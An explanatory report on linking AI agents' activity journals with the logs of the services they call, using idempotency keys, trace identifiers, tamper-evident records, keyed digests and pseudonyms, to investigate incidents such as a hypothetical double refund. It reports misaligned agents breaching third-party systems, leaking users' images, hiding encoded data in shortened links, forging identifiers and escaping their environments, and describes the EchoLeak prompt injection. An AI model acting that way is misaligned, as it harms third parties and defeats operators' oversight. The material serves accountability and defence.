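Many services also return a request number with each reply. The journal should save this number because the service's staff can look it up most easily. After a timeout, though, the operator doesn't have it. The payment company Adyen suggests setting up automatic notifications, which it sends separately, to help customers track down missing responses. The operator can be sure of having an identifier after a timeout only if it created that identifier before sending the request.

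### Idempotency keys

An idempotency key is a value that the sender attaches to a request so that the service can recognise a repeat. Stripe's *Designing robust and predictable APIs with idempotency* describes how this works for payments. If an operation succeeded but the reply never reached the customer, the customer can resend the request with the same key, and Stripe returns the stored result instead of charging again.

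Stripe also compares the new request with the original and returns an error if they differ. If the lamp shop's agent had retried with $45 instead of $40, it would have received an error rather than a second refund or a misleading success message. Stripe may delete keys once they are 24 hours old, and a retry with a deleted key counts as a new request. Stripe's *Advanced error handling* therefore advises customers to retry only within 24 hours of the original request, then stop and find out what happened. An agent that resumes an unfinished task after a weekend could easily miss that deadline.

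A key also handles the case that the models in Li's tests got wrong, where the original request is still on its way, because the service itself makes the comparison when each request arrives. This works only if the service claims the key before acting. Jarmak points out that if the service only checks for a stored result, it can find none for either of two copies that arrive together and carry out both.

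Jarmak recommends a key that identifies the intended action, stays the same for every retry, and changes for new work. A fresh key for each attempt doesn't prevent duplicates, because the service treats every retry as new work. A key that is too broad can make the service treat new work as a retry. If the lamp shop built its keys from the order number and the amount, a customer with two scratched shades would get only one refund. The service would answer the second request with the stored result of the first, and the agent would probably report two refunds.

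For the lamp shop, the key could combine the task number and the item. The harness should build the key, since a model that treats the first refund as failed might well generate a different key for the retry. The refund tool would also have to require the item as an input. Otherwise, the harness couldn't determine whether a second call for $40 was a retry or a refund for the other shade.

Idempotency keys also help investigators because they appear in both parties' records. The key identifies the intended refund, and each attempt at it has its own call identifier. Whop, an online marketplace, adds a header to stored replies, so an operator that saves the header can tell a repeated reply from a new execution. Without it, an investigator might count two identical success messages as two payments.

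### Where identifiers get lost

The most common problem is probably that ordinary software doesn't pass an identifier on. The harness may add the header correctly, but the library that builds the request may leave it out. The video platform that Dang and colleagues studied had this problem even though one company controlled all the programs. W3C's rules also break the chain in some cases. For instance, a system that can't read the header's version should start a new trace.

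Agents also write and run their own scripts, which can contact websites without using the tools to which the harness adds identifiers. A gateway could add the header to all outgoing traffic, but most web traffic is encrypted, so the gateway would have to decrypt each request and encrypt it again. A gateway that can't do this can record only the time, the destination and the amount of data.

Sub-agents are another weak point, especially when they run on another machine or start later. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)* describes a typical case in Drupal, an open-source system for building websites. Drupal stored its identifiers for agents and sub-agents in specially formatted tags, which the page calls "an undocumented convention with no owner". When developers added a new tag for agent threads, it appeared in the log, but none of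 the existing tools could read it. The page proposes using OpenTelemetry's conversation field instead.

Delayed effects are harder to trace because the call may end long before they happen. Suppose an agent schedules a newsletter on Friday and the email company sends it on Monday. The company's server starts the sending job itself, after the request that carried the agent's identifier has ended. The call record can still link the newsletter to the agent if it contains the scheduled job's number and the company logs the same number when it sends the newsletter. An investigator can then trace the email to the job, the job to the call, and the call to the run.

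Some credentials have no room for the extra information. Responding to the May call for comments on the IETF draft, Sweeney (2026), an engineer, asked how a chain of agents would stay linked if one step used a cookie or a plain API key. The question is important in practice because many of the services that agents use still rely on such credentials.

### The double refund, resolved

Suppose the lamp shop had kept a journal and the payment company had kept call records, but the shop's harness had made a fresh idempotency key for every call. The two records of each refund would look like this:

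| | Call 1 | Call 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal: run and task | Run 208, task 5531 | Run 208, task 5531 |
| Journal: time of entry | 10:02:11 | 10:02:44 |
| Journal: idempotency key | 5531-a | 5531-b |
| Journal: last state | Sent | Result saved |
| Call record: received identifiers | Run 208, call 1, key 5531-a | Run 208, call 2, key 5531-b |
| Call record: request number | 70118 | 70126 |
| Call record: outcome | Refund 3301, $40.00 | Refund 3302, $40.00 |

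Both refunds came from run 208. Task 5531 was a staff request for one refund, so the second was a mistake. If two shades had been scratched, the task would have been for two refunds, or there would have been two tasks.

The call identifiers also indicate that the repeat came from the model. There are two separate tool calls, which fits the transcript, where the model called the tool again after the timeout. If the network had delivered one request twice, the payment company would have two records for call 1. If the client software had retried automatically, the journal would probably have one tool call with two attempts under it.

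The payment company didn't stop the second refund because the two requests had different keys, which marked them as separate refunds. If the harness had sent the same key both times, the company would have answered the second request with refund 3301, and the customer would have received $40. The joined records don't show the model's full reasoning, but the shop can fix the problem without it.

### Comparing the two records

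The same comparison can cover every call in a period. The shop should ask the payment company for all the call records on its account, including those without a run identifier, because a search for run 208's identifiers alone cannot find calls that are missing from the journal.

| Where the call appears | Likely explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Both records, same content | The call happened as the journal describes | Whether the task allowed it |
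| Journal only | The request never arrived, the identifier got lost, or the service has no record | The call's last state, then the service log by time and content |
| Service log only | Someone else used the credential, the run used a route outside the journal, or somebody deleted an entry | Who held the credential, and whether the journal's numbering has a gap |
| Both records, different content | Software changed the request, two calls had the same identifier, or somebody altered a record | Unit conversions, default values and the order of events |

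Matching records can still contain an error. The lamp shop's two refunds appear in both records with the same content, so this comparison alone would pass them. The error appears only when someone counts the completed refunds and compares that number with what the task called for. An operator that wants to catch such mistakes early needs to include this count in its routine checks.

When a call appears only in the journal, its state narrows the possible explanations. If the call reached "acknowledged", the service must have received it, so the service's records are incomplete or the investigator searched them incorrectly. If it stopped at "sent", the request may never have arrived. The investigator should also allow time for queued work to finish before concluding that nothing happened.

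A call that appears only in the service log is usually the most serious finding. It can also be the most common if the shop's staff and its agents share a credential, because every refund an employee makes by hand will look like an unrecorded call. Separate credentials remove most of these false alarms. Numbering the journal entries consecutively also helps. If the journal goes from call 6 to call 8 and the payment company has a call 7, somebody has probably removed an entry. If the extra call has no number, the run may have used a route the journal doesn't record, or someone else may have used the credential.

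Differences in content are often harmless. The shop may write $40.00 where the payment company writes 4,000 cents, and digests of the two would never match, so the parties have to agree on a format for each field before comparing records. If every call differs in the same way, the likely cause is a conversion, but a single call with a different amount needs a closer look.

### Records that an agent cannot easily alter

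Because an identifier in a header is only text, an agent that can write its own requests can leave it out, invent one or copy another run's. A service can trust something it checks itself, such as a credential, more than the identifier.

Kühlewind and Birkholz show how to combine the two. In one of their examples, the server that issues an agent's access token puts the trace identifier inside it, along with the user and the agent in the order in which they passed on authority. The server signs the token, so the agent can't change the identifier without invalidating the token. A token normally lasts for several calls, so the header is still useful for telling those calls apart. An investigator could rely on the token to identify the run and treat the header as helpful but unproven detail.

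A signed token can still be stolen, and agents passed credentials to one another during the Hugging Face intrusion. The draft therefore proposes credentials that work only with a secret key held by the software they belong to, so a copied token would be useless by itself. But if one agent persuaded another to send a request on its behalf, the service would still record the wrong run.

The software that writes the journal also needs protection. According to the draft, an agent that records itself can produce useful monitoring data but can't prove anything to an outsider. The recorder should run under a separate account, preferably on a separate machine, and the agent should be able to send it new entries but not read, edit or delete old ones. Agents had administrator access to one of OpenAI's servers, so a separate folder on the same machine would not be enough.

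Each journal entry includes a digest of the one before it, so later changes can be detected. If someone changes $40 to $400 in entry 3, the digest of entry 3 no longer matches the copy in entry 4. A person who controls the whole journal could recalculate every later digest or delete the last few entries. To limit this, the operator can regularly send the newest digest to an outside party. If the operator does so every minute, an intruder can rewrite at most about a minute of entries undetected.

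The draft gives this role to a transparency log, an independent record that accepts new entries but never changes old ones. Once the log returns a receipt for an entry, nobody can credibly deny that the entry existed in that form. The log protects false entries as well as true ones, so it matters whether the recorder was honest and how soon it submitted each entry.

A service can also sign its call records and return them as receipts. The lamp shop then couldn't invent a refund the payment company never made, and the company couldn't later deny one it had made. The receipt for the first refund would have been lost with the reply, so the shop would need a way to request it again, for example by its idempotency key. A signature shows who issued a record, but the record could still be wrong if the company made a mistake.

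### What existing systems record

Most research on agent logging deals with the operator's side. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies from 2024 to August 2026 and found that existing systems record individual model and tool calls in detail, along with inputs, outputs, timing and cost. The systems less consistently record how those calls connect across agents and outside components, which an investigator needs to know to trace a service log back to a run.

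They also found that fewer systems record an agent's permissions or its reasoning. Permissions are the more serious omission for tracing external effects, because without them the lamp shop could show that run 208 issued two refunds but not whether it was authorized to issue either.

Most of the systems collect their records from inside the agent's own software, where details such as the task and the current step are easy to get. A smaller group collects them from outside, at a gateway or in the operating system. One of these, AgentSight, monitors an agent's encrypted traffic and its effects on the machine without any changes to the agent's software, so it could record requests from a script the agent had written. But systems that collect from outside usually have to infer which agent and task a request belongs to. Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that combine both kinds of record.

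The survey is good evidence of what researchers have built but weaker on what companies do, because it left out industrial documentation that lacked technical and empirical detail. Some commercial products may therefore do better than the survey suggests.

### The IETF draft

The most complete public proposal for joining records across organisations is the draft by Kühlewind and Birkholz, of Ericsson and the German research institute Fraunhofer SIT. In their example, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. To claim a refund, the user needs to know which of the three agents made the mistake.

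The draft proposes four types of record:

| Record | What it contains | Example for the lamp shop |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction | Instructions, approvals and replies | The staff member's request for a $40 refund |
| Action | A call to a tool or service | The refund request |
| Delegation | Authority that one party gives to another, with its limits | A sub-agent's permission to issue refunds up to $50 |
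| Authorization transition | A change in what an agent may do | A manager's approval of a larger refund |

All four would share a trace identifier, and each would reference the event that led to it. Under the proposal, the W3C header could be a starting point, extended to cover identity, delegation and permissions. An agent's permissions can change during a run, so a record of its credential alone doesn't show what it was allowed to do at a given time. The authorization records would show that.

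The draft is unclear about who writes the action records. In its overview, the agent produces them and the service produces separate "service records". But service records are not among the four types, and the draft describes action records as coming from the place where the action took effect. This matters because a join between two records from the same party is not an independent check.

The draft is also a long way from becoming a standard. The current version, dated 7 September 2026, is an individual submission without the IETF's endorsement, and it expires on 11 March 2027 unless its authors renew it. Its field names are placeholders, and most of the formats are listed as future work. IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026) records that the organisation declined a request for a session on the subject on 6 July. The session was meant to form a working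 group, and its proponents included someone from Microsoft. The authors published the current version two months later, so they are evidently still working on the draft, but an operator that wants joined records soon will have to agree on formats directly with its service providers.

### Services that do not cooperate

A service provider has little reason to keep these records. The operator gets a clearer account of its agent's behaviour, while the service pays for extra storage and may produce evidence against itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) concludes more generally that once agents cross organisational boundaries, controls move increasingly beyond the reach of the organisation that deployed the agents. The IETF draft states that it doesn't solve the problem of a hostile service that refuses to record what happened.

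The objection is weakest for services with paying customers. Payment companies already offer idempotency keys because duplicate payments are expensive for them too. They would mainly have to save the identifiers they receive and let customers search for them. They could then settle disputes like the lamp shop's more quickly. A large customer can also require this in its contract.

The objection is much stronger for public websites that agents visit without an account. The Philadelphia police had no contract with Anthropic and no reason to look for a trace header on an anonymous tip. Many web servers don't log such headers unless someone changes the settings. An operator could deliberately put its identifiers in the web address, where the "oai" tags were, but some websites would reject addresses with unexpected additions.

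An operator can use some of the design without the services' help. It can keep a journal, refuse to repeat a call whose last recorded status is "sent", and check the state of the service before continuing. It can also send identifiers to services that ignore them, since a few may turn out to have logged them. But it can't check its journal against the services' records to find missing calls, so it would have to rely on the journal being complete.

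The journal is also incomplete whenever an agent finds a route the operator didn't know about. The best protection is to block all outgoing traffic except what passes through the gateway that keeps the journal. Even then, the journal would miss requests an agent sends from an outside machine, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

If an agent uses a stolen credential on such a route, the service will record the activity under the credential owner's name. The owner might notice it, but the operator would not find it by checking its own account. If the agent uses no credential, as in the Medicare break-in, there is no account to check. Joined records are therefore most useful for accidents like the double refund, where the agent stays on the routes the operator gave it. An agent that has escaped its environment may leave no entry in the journal, and an investigator would again have to match records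 by time and content.

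## Protecting request content, and who may see it

Matching records by content requires someone to look at that content, and much of it is private. In the double refund case, identifiers are enough for most of the matching, but the lamp shop's transcript also contains the customer's name and complaint, and perhaps a photograph of the scratched shade. An investigator seldom needs all of that to find out which run sent a request. A company may well refuse to share any records if it must share all of them to settle one question.

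### What is sensitive in the records

Prompts and request bodies are the most obvious content to protect. A prompt can contain a medical history or a draft contract, and a request body can contain a bank account number. After a break-in, the request body may also contain a working attack. *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said other companies would decide whether to disclose the vulnerabilities OpenAI's agents had found in their systems. Publishing a log entry that shows such a vulnerability is dangerous until the system's owner has fixed the flaw.

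Web addresses are easier to overlook. When an agent searches a website, the search terms usually become part of the address, which the website saves in its log. OpenAI describes how an attacker can trick a model into loading an address with private data at the end, then read the data in the receiving site's log. The same disclosure happens without an attacker if an agent looks up a named customer's illness. Logging software often treats the address as a routine technical detail. Redpanda, for example, lists the full address among the standard fields for a web request, alongside the status code and size.

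Anyone who finds a credential in a log can use it until its owner replaces it. A logged credential can also make the wrong person look responsible. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents read US Census Bureau data with publicly available developer keys. A log of those requests would presumably point to the developers who owned the keys.

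A log can be revealing even if it contains no request content. If a company's agents start contacting a bankruptcy lawyer's booking system every morning, the times and the lawyer's name are enough to start a rumour about its finances.

### The images from ChatGPT users

An agent's external effect can itself be a leak of private data. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents in its research environment had taken images that ChatGPT users had uploaded and posted them on image-hosting sites. The disclosure came in an update to *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI's page on its review of past agent activity. The company had found 53 instances by 25 September. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reports that the images came from users who had not opted out of training on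 their data. The links were not publicly listed, and the hosts had removed most, but not all, of the images.

According to Constantin, OpenAI removes account details before it trains a model on such data, then runs a filter that removes names, contact details and account numbers. The company says it cannot link the images back to accounts, so it presumably cannot notify the people concerned. Removing these details ordinarily protects users, but after the leak it also left OpenAI unable to identify the people the agents' actions had affected.

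A photograph without a name may still show a face, or a letter with an address on it. OpenAI has not said whether the ChatGPT users' images it posted online show real people. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that the reported figure of 53 could mean 53 images or 53 users with several images each.

To trace one of these images, an investigator has to connect a run, a host and a file. The link is the easiest value to search for, but an unlisted link normally works for anyone who has it, so pasting it into a report gives every reader access to the image until the host removes it. The transcript that contains the link therefore needs the same protection as the image.

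The investigator could instead send the host a digest of the image file. The host computes the digest of each file it stores and deletes any that match, so nobody has to send the image again. This fails if the host has resized or compressed the image, because any change to a file changes its digest.

A user reports in the OpenAI forum post *Privacy incident exposes risks in screen-capable agents* that an AI agent captured private material from a screen, and that a support agent then asked for a screenshot of the material with "only the sensitive part blurred". The user refused and instead sent exact times, transcript references and digests of the captured images. This is one person's account, and the deletion request was still unresolved when the user wrote the post, so it doesn't show whether the digests were enough to find the data. The support agent's request does show how easily an investigation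 can create another copy of the private material it is meant to contain.

The risk extends beyond training data. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told Mills that a business customer's agent could plausibly have access to sensitive information and take an action that reveals some of it.

### Recording metadata only

The simplest protection is to keep the content out of the record. Redpanda recommends its metadata-only setting for agents that handle regulated or sensitive traffic. It also has separate capture settings for each model provider, but these control what the gateway records about its own traffic, not what goes into an agent's transcript. A company that changed only the provider settings could believe it had stopped recording prompts while the transcripts still contained all of them.

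With metadata alone, the lamp shop's investigator could still trace both refunds to run 208. But the investigator could not tell from the shop's records whether the two calls were for the same order, or whether the staff member had asked for one refund or two, so the shop could not show that the second refund was a mistake.

Web addresses need a separate decision about how much of each one to keep. Cutting off everything after the question mark removes most search terms, though some websites put them earlier in the address. Cutting more can destroy evidence. Oreskovic summarises a *New York Times* report that OpenAI's agents created nearly a million shortened links in July, containing encoded pieces of information that could together work as a computer program. A log that kept only website names would show heavy use of a link-shortening service, but not what the agents had stored there.

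### Why a plain digest is not enough

A digest seems to offer a compromise. The shop and the payment company can each save a digest of the request, delete the request itself, and later compare digests to check whether they had the same content. A digest function such as SHA-256 always produces the same digest from the same content, and nobody knows a practical way to calculate the content from the digest.

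If a log contains the digest of a ten-digit phone number, an attacker can recover the number by computing the digest of all 10 billion possibilities and looking for a match. A single graphics card can try a billion a second, so this takes 10 seconds.

The lamp shop's refunds would be even easier to guess. With 10,000 possible order numbers and amounts up to $500.00 in one-cent steps, there are 500 million possible refunds, and the attacker could try them all in half a second. A common precaution is to mix a different random value into each digest and save that value beside it. This forces the attacker to start again for every entry, but it adds little protection because each entry still takes only half a second.

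Plain digests work well when the content is long and random. A credential with 128 random bits has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, far too many to try. Two companies in the position of OpenAI and Hugging Face on 20 July could therefore compare digests of the credentials they had found to look for matches, without either showing the other a working credential.

### A separate key for each call

For guessable content, the digest needs a secret. HMAC, a standard method for computing a keyed digest, combines the content *m* with a secret key *K*:

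```
HMAC(K, m) = H( (K ⊕ opad) ‖ H( (K ⊕ ipad) ‖ m ) )
```

H is an ordinary digest function, opad and ipad are two fixed patterns of bits, ⊕ combines two values bit by bit, and ‖ joins one value to the next. The method pads the key to the length H works with. Anyone who wants to test a guess about the content now needs the key as well. A random 256-bit key has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so the attacker who found the phone number in 10 seconds could not try them all.

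If the shop used the same key for all its calls, it could not give that key to an investigator who needed to check one refund without also letting the investigator test guesses about every other refund. It should therefore use a separate key for each call. It doesn't have to store thousands of them, because it can compute each one from a master key:

```
key for call 1 = HMAC(master key, "run 208, call 1")
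```

The key for call 1 reveals neither the master key nor the key for call 2.

The rest of the procedure below is an illustration built from standard tools, not a published protocol or an existing product.

1. The shop's harness writes the request in a format that both companies have agreed on, such as "refund; payment 90315; 4000; USD".
2. It computes the key for this call, then the keyed digest, and saves the digest in the run journal before it sends anything.
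3. It sends the request and the call's key to the payment company over an encrypted connection.
4. The payment company computes the digest from the request as it arrived, saves the digest in its call record and discards the key.
5. To check a call later, the shop releases that call's key. Anyone who has a copy of the request, or can reconstruct it, can then compute the digest and compare it with both records.

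The payment company learns nothing from the key that it couldn't already see in the request. The key protects the request's content from anyone who reads the logs later, such as a thief, a curious employee or an investigator working on another case. The company has to keep the key out of its ordinary request logs, or this protection is lost. The shop can't cheat by releasing a false key, because it has no practical way to find one that would make different content produce the digest already in the payment company's record.

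The two companies can also compare digests routinely without releasing any keys. If the digests for a call match, the payment company received what the shop sent.

This protection limits what an investigator can learn. Comparing digests shows only whether the content matches exactly, so a mismatch could mean a $400 refund or just a stray space. Two identical refunds also have different digests, because each call has its own key, so the investigator can't spot the repeat at once as they could with plain digests. When content is easy to guess, such as a refund amount, releasing the key is equivalent to releasing the content, since the investigator can try every amount in well under a second. A long email is too hard to guess, so the key only lets someone confirm a copy they already have.

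The shop can also make all its digests permanently uncheckable by deleting the master key. That may be a reasonable way to retire old records, but a shop could also do it to hide something. The payment company could protect itself by keeping its own copies of the call keys in a separate store with stricter access, but it would then have to keep those keys secure too.

### A different name for the run at each service

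The identifiers can reveal what an agent did even if nobody can read the content of its requests. Suppose the lamp shop's agent also emails the customer to confirm the refund. If the payment company and the email company both receive the identifier "run 208", they can combine their logs and see what the agent did at each. If enough services combined their logs, they could reconstruct most of what the shop did in a day.

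The shop can prevent this by giving each service a different pseudonym for the same run, which it computes from another secret:

```
pseudonym = HMAC(naming key, "run 208" ‖ name of the service)
```

The records of the three calls might then look like this, with invented and shortened values:

| | Call 1 | Call 2 | Call 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service | Payment company | Payment company | Email company |
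| Run in the shop's journal | 208 | 208 | 208 |
| Run in the service's record | 7c1e… | 7c1e… | b904… |
| Digest in both records | 51fa… | e06d… | 93b7… |
| Outcome in the service's record | Refund 3301 | Refund 3302 | Email sent |

The payment company can tell that both refunds came from one run, but it can't find that run in the email company's log by searching for the name. To resolve the double refund, the shop discloses that 7c1e… is run 208, releases the keys for calls 1 and 2, and shows the one line of its journal that describes task 5531. The investigator can then confirm that the run refunded $40 twice on the same payment when the task called for one refund. The investigator doesn't see the email, the customer's complaint or any of the shop's other refunds.

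The arrangement works only if every shared value changes from one service to the next. The idempotency key 5531-a, for example, contains the task number, so the shop would have to replace it with a value made for the payment company alone. The same applies to the trace identifier in the W3C header and any identifier inside an access token.

Pseudonyms also prevent an investigator from following a trace identifier from one service to the next, which is one of its main benefits. The investigator instead has to go back to the shop at every step. If the shop refuses to help or has lost its naming key, the investigator can only match records by time and content.

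That kind of matching also limits the protection pseudonyms give. The payment company has a record of a refund to a certain customer at 10:02:46, and the email company has a record of a message to the same customer two seconds later. Services determined to combine their logs can often do so without the run's name, but pseudonyms prevent them from finding everything with one search.

### What investigators need to see

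The case for releasing one call at a time is strongest when an investigator wants to know which run caused an effect. To learn why the agent did it, the investigator usually needs to read the content. Ezell and colleagues give the example of EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office software. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions that made Copilot disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. The public notices cover what happened, but not why the software's filters missed the instructions or whether the model mistook them for the user's own. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the model's written reasoning. In a real attack, those records could contain the data the attacker was after.

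They recommend disclosure in stages. An incident report would contain a redacted log, or only the parts that aren't sensitive, such as tool results that reveal nothing about the user. It would also give the exact version of the model and basic facts about each tool. Developers and operators would keep the complete inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it, and provide them to investigators on request. For a serious incident, investigators might also need to run the model again, on the developer's premises or through a special interface. METR and Redwood's investigators got on-site access to transcripts at OpenAI, but not to the main model.

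The proposal is sensible, but it depends on who does the redacting. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that developers have poor incentives to share some of their findings. If the developer had saved a keyed digest of each entry when the agent made the call, an investigator who later obtained an entry could check that nobody had changed it. The digests would also show how many entries the developer had left out of the report, but not whether those entries mattered.

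Within a company, who can read transcripts often depends on a setting that few people look at. In Redpanda, for example, the administrator is the only ready-made role that can read transcripts, but every ready-made policy template also grants that permission, even the read-only one. A manager who gave a colleague the read-only template as a precaution would therefore give them access to customers' prompts. Redpanda's audit log has its own permission and hides known types of secrets, so it is a better starting point for someone who only needs to know which user was accountable for an action, though it may still show people's identities.

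### Retention rules

Access rules are useful only while the records exist. The European Union's AI Act (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. This category includes many systems used in hiring, credit scoring and education. Articles 19 and 26 require both the company that supplies such a system and the organisation that uses it to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise.

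These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Even then, the Act will require only part of what a join needs. A refund agent like the lamp shop's is probably not high-risk. The rules cover those who supply or use the AI system, so a payment company that only receives requests from someone else's agent has no duty under these articles to keep its half of the record. The articles also don't require the two halves to share an identifier.

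Model providers mostly keep content for about a month. OpenAI applies the same 30-day limit to the compliance logs it offers business customers, and advises customers who want to keep the logs longer to download them continuously.

Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reported on 2 September that Anthropic was backing away from its 30-day data retention rule for its most capable models after complaints from business customers, and that a new safeguards system would "eventually" give them the privacy protections of zero retention. But Anthropic's *API and data retention* still requires 30 days for those models, and for the later Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, unless Anthropic expressly authorises an exception. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, its policies for these models also apply when customers reach them through Amazon, Google or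 Microsoft. Amazon's cloud company, AWS, blocks requests to models that require retention if the customer has zero retention switched on.

Ezell and colleagues would let developers delete complete logs after an initial period, which would be extended if an investigation becomes necessary. The initial period would be longer for riskier work, such as making purchases through a user's account. They suggest restricting who qualifies for zero retention, which they accept may make a full investigation impossible.

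### When the two records no longer overlap

A join can cover only the period for which both parties still have records. Suppose the lamp shop keeps its journal for six months, the payment company keeps its call records for 90 days, and the model provider keeps its log for 30 days. On 10 September, the journal goes back to 10 March, the call records to 12 June, and the model provider's log to 11 August. The shop can match its journal against the payment company's records only from 12 June and against the model provider's log only from 11 August, so it can't check the first three months of the journal against either.

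If the double refund took place on 1 June, both calls would appear only in the journal, because the payment company would have deleted its records of them on 30 August. An investigator might wrongly conclude that the requests never arrived, so they should check the date of the oldest entry in each log before interpreting any gap.

Three incidents from 2026 show how much a log's retention period can matter. The last two columns give the dates on which each event would have been deleted from hypothetical logs kept for 30 and 90 days.

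| Event | Date | Other party heard from the AI company | 30-day log ends | 90-day log ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last day of the Hugging Face intrusion | 13 July | 20 July | 12 August | 11 October |
| False homicide tip in Philadelphia | 18 July | 7 October | 17 August | 16 October |
| Medicare break-in | 19 June in Australia | 11 September | 19 July | 17 September |

If logs were kept for 30 days, Hugging Face would have had time to compare records, but the police and Services Australia would not. Keeping them for 90 days would have left the police nine days and Services Australia six. The police still had the tip, but an organisation should not have to rely on luck. Even six months can be too short, since Anthropic found its earliest known break-in, from January, only in August.

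*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026) reports that OpenAI is working backward month by month from the Hugging Face incident. This order makes the problem worse because OpenAI reaches the oldest months last, when services are more likely to have deleted their logs. When OpenAI published its update on 25 September, a service that keeps logs for 90 days had records only back to 27 June. Mills reports that the full investigation could take months.

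An operator can reduce the loss by asking services to preserve their records for certain dates as soon as it suspects an incident, even before it understands what happened. Services could also keep some parts of a record longer than others. A call record with a pseudonym, a time, an outcome and a keyed digest is small and reveals fairly little, so a service could reasonably keep it for a year and delete the request itself after 30 days. The operator would need to keep its keys for the same year.

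### The privacy objection

The most serious objection to linking these records is that doing so builds a surveillance system. Stable identifiers let whoever holds them follow a person's activity from one service to another, and a central store of journals would let its owner do this for everyone in it. The lamp shop's journal records which staff member asked for what and when. A government, a model provider or a large employer with many such journals could learn a great deal about people who had done nothing wrong. Even if the holder promises to use the records only for investigations, a court order, a theft or a change of management can lead to other uses. *Visibility into AI Agents*, which proposed identifiers and activity logs for agents, also discussed their implications for privacy and the concentration of power.

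Supporters of linked records can reply that nobody needs to hold both sets of records. The shop keeps its journal and keys, the payment company keeps its call records, and the two companies link their records one call at a time when there is a reason to. A thief who copied the payment company's call records would find pseudonyms that mean nothing elsewhere and digests that can't be checked against guesses without the shop's keys, but could still read the accounts, times and outcomes.

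OpenAI has developed a version of separate custody for a different purpose. It announced Private Safety Processing on 19 August and was then testing it with early customers. The system looks for misuse across related conversations without letting OpenAI's staff read them. The content stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's machines under encryption keys that the customer controls. When the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert. The customer can read the details and choose whether to share them. Under a legal exception, OpenAI still keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review.

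This division protects honest customers well, but it leaves an investigator with little evidence if the customer caused the harm and prefers not to share the request content. Tracing external effects would need a way to compel the release of a particular call's content, through a contract, a regulator or a court.

Releasing records call by call also works only if somebody already knows which call to ask about. Anthropic didn't know that in July, when it found its break-ins by searching its own transcripts. OpenAI found the user images during a similar review of what Altman called "petabytes of agent activity logs". If no one could search readable transcripts in bulk, incidents like these would mostly stay hidden.

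The best compromise is probably to let operators search their own transcripts and to give everyone else access to one call at a time. Outsiders would not get a central store, and the searches that found the incidents of 2026 would still be possible. However, the operator would decide what to search for, and might choose not to search thoroughly.

Separate custody gives much less protection to the people in the operator's own records. The lamp shop's owner can read every instruction that the staff give the agent, even if the payment company sees only pseudonyms. The employees' protection has to come from ordinary limits on the owner, such as deleting prompts early and recording each time someone opens a transcript. OpenAI already records every authenticated request to read its compliance logs.
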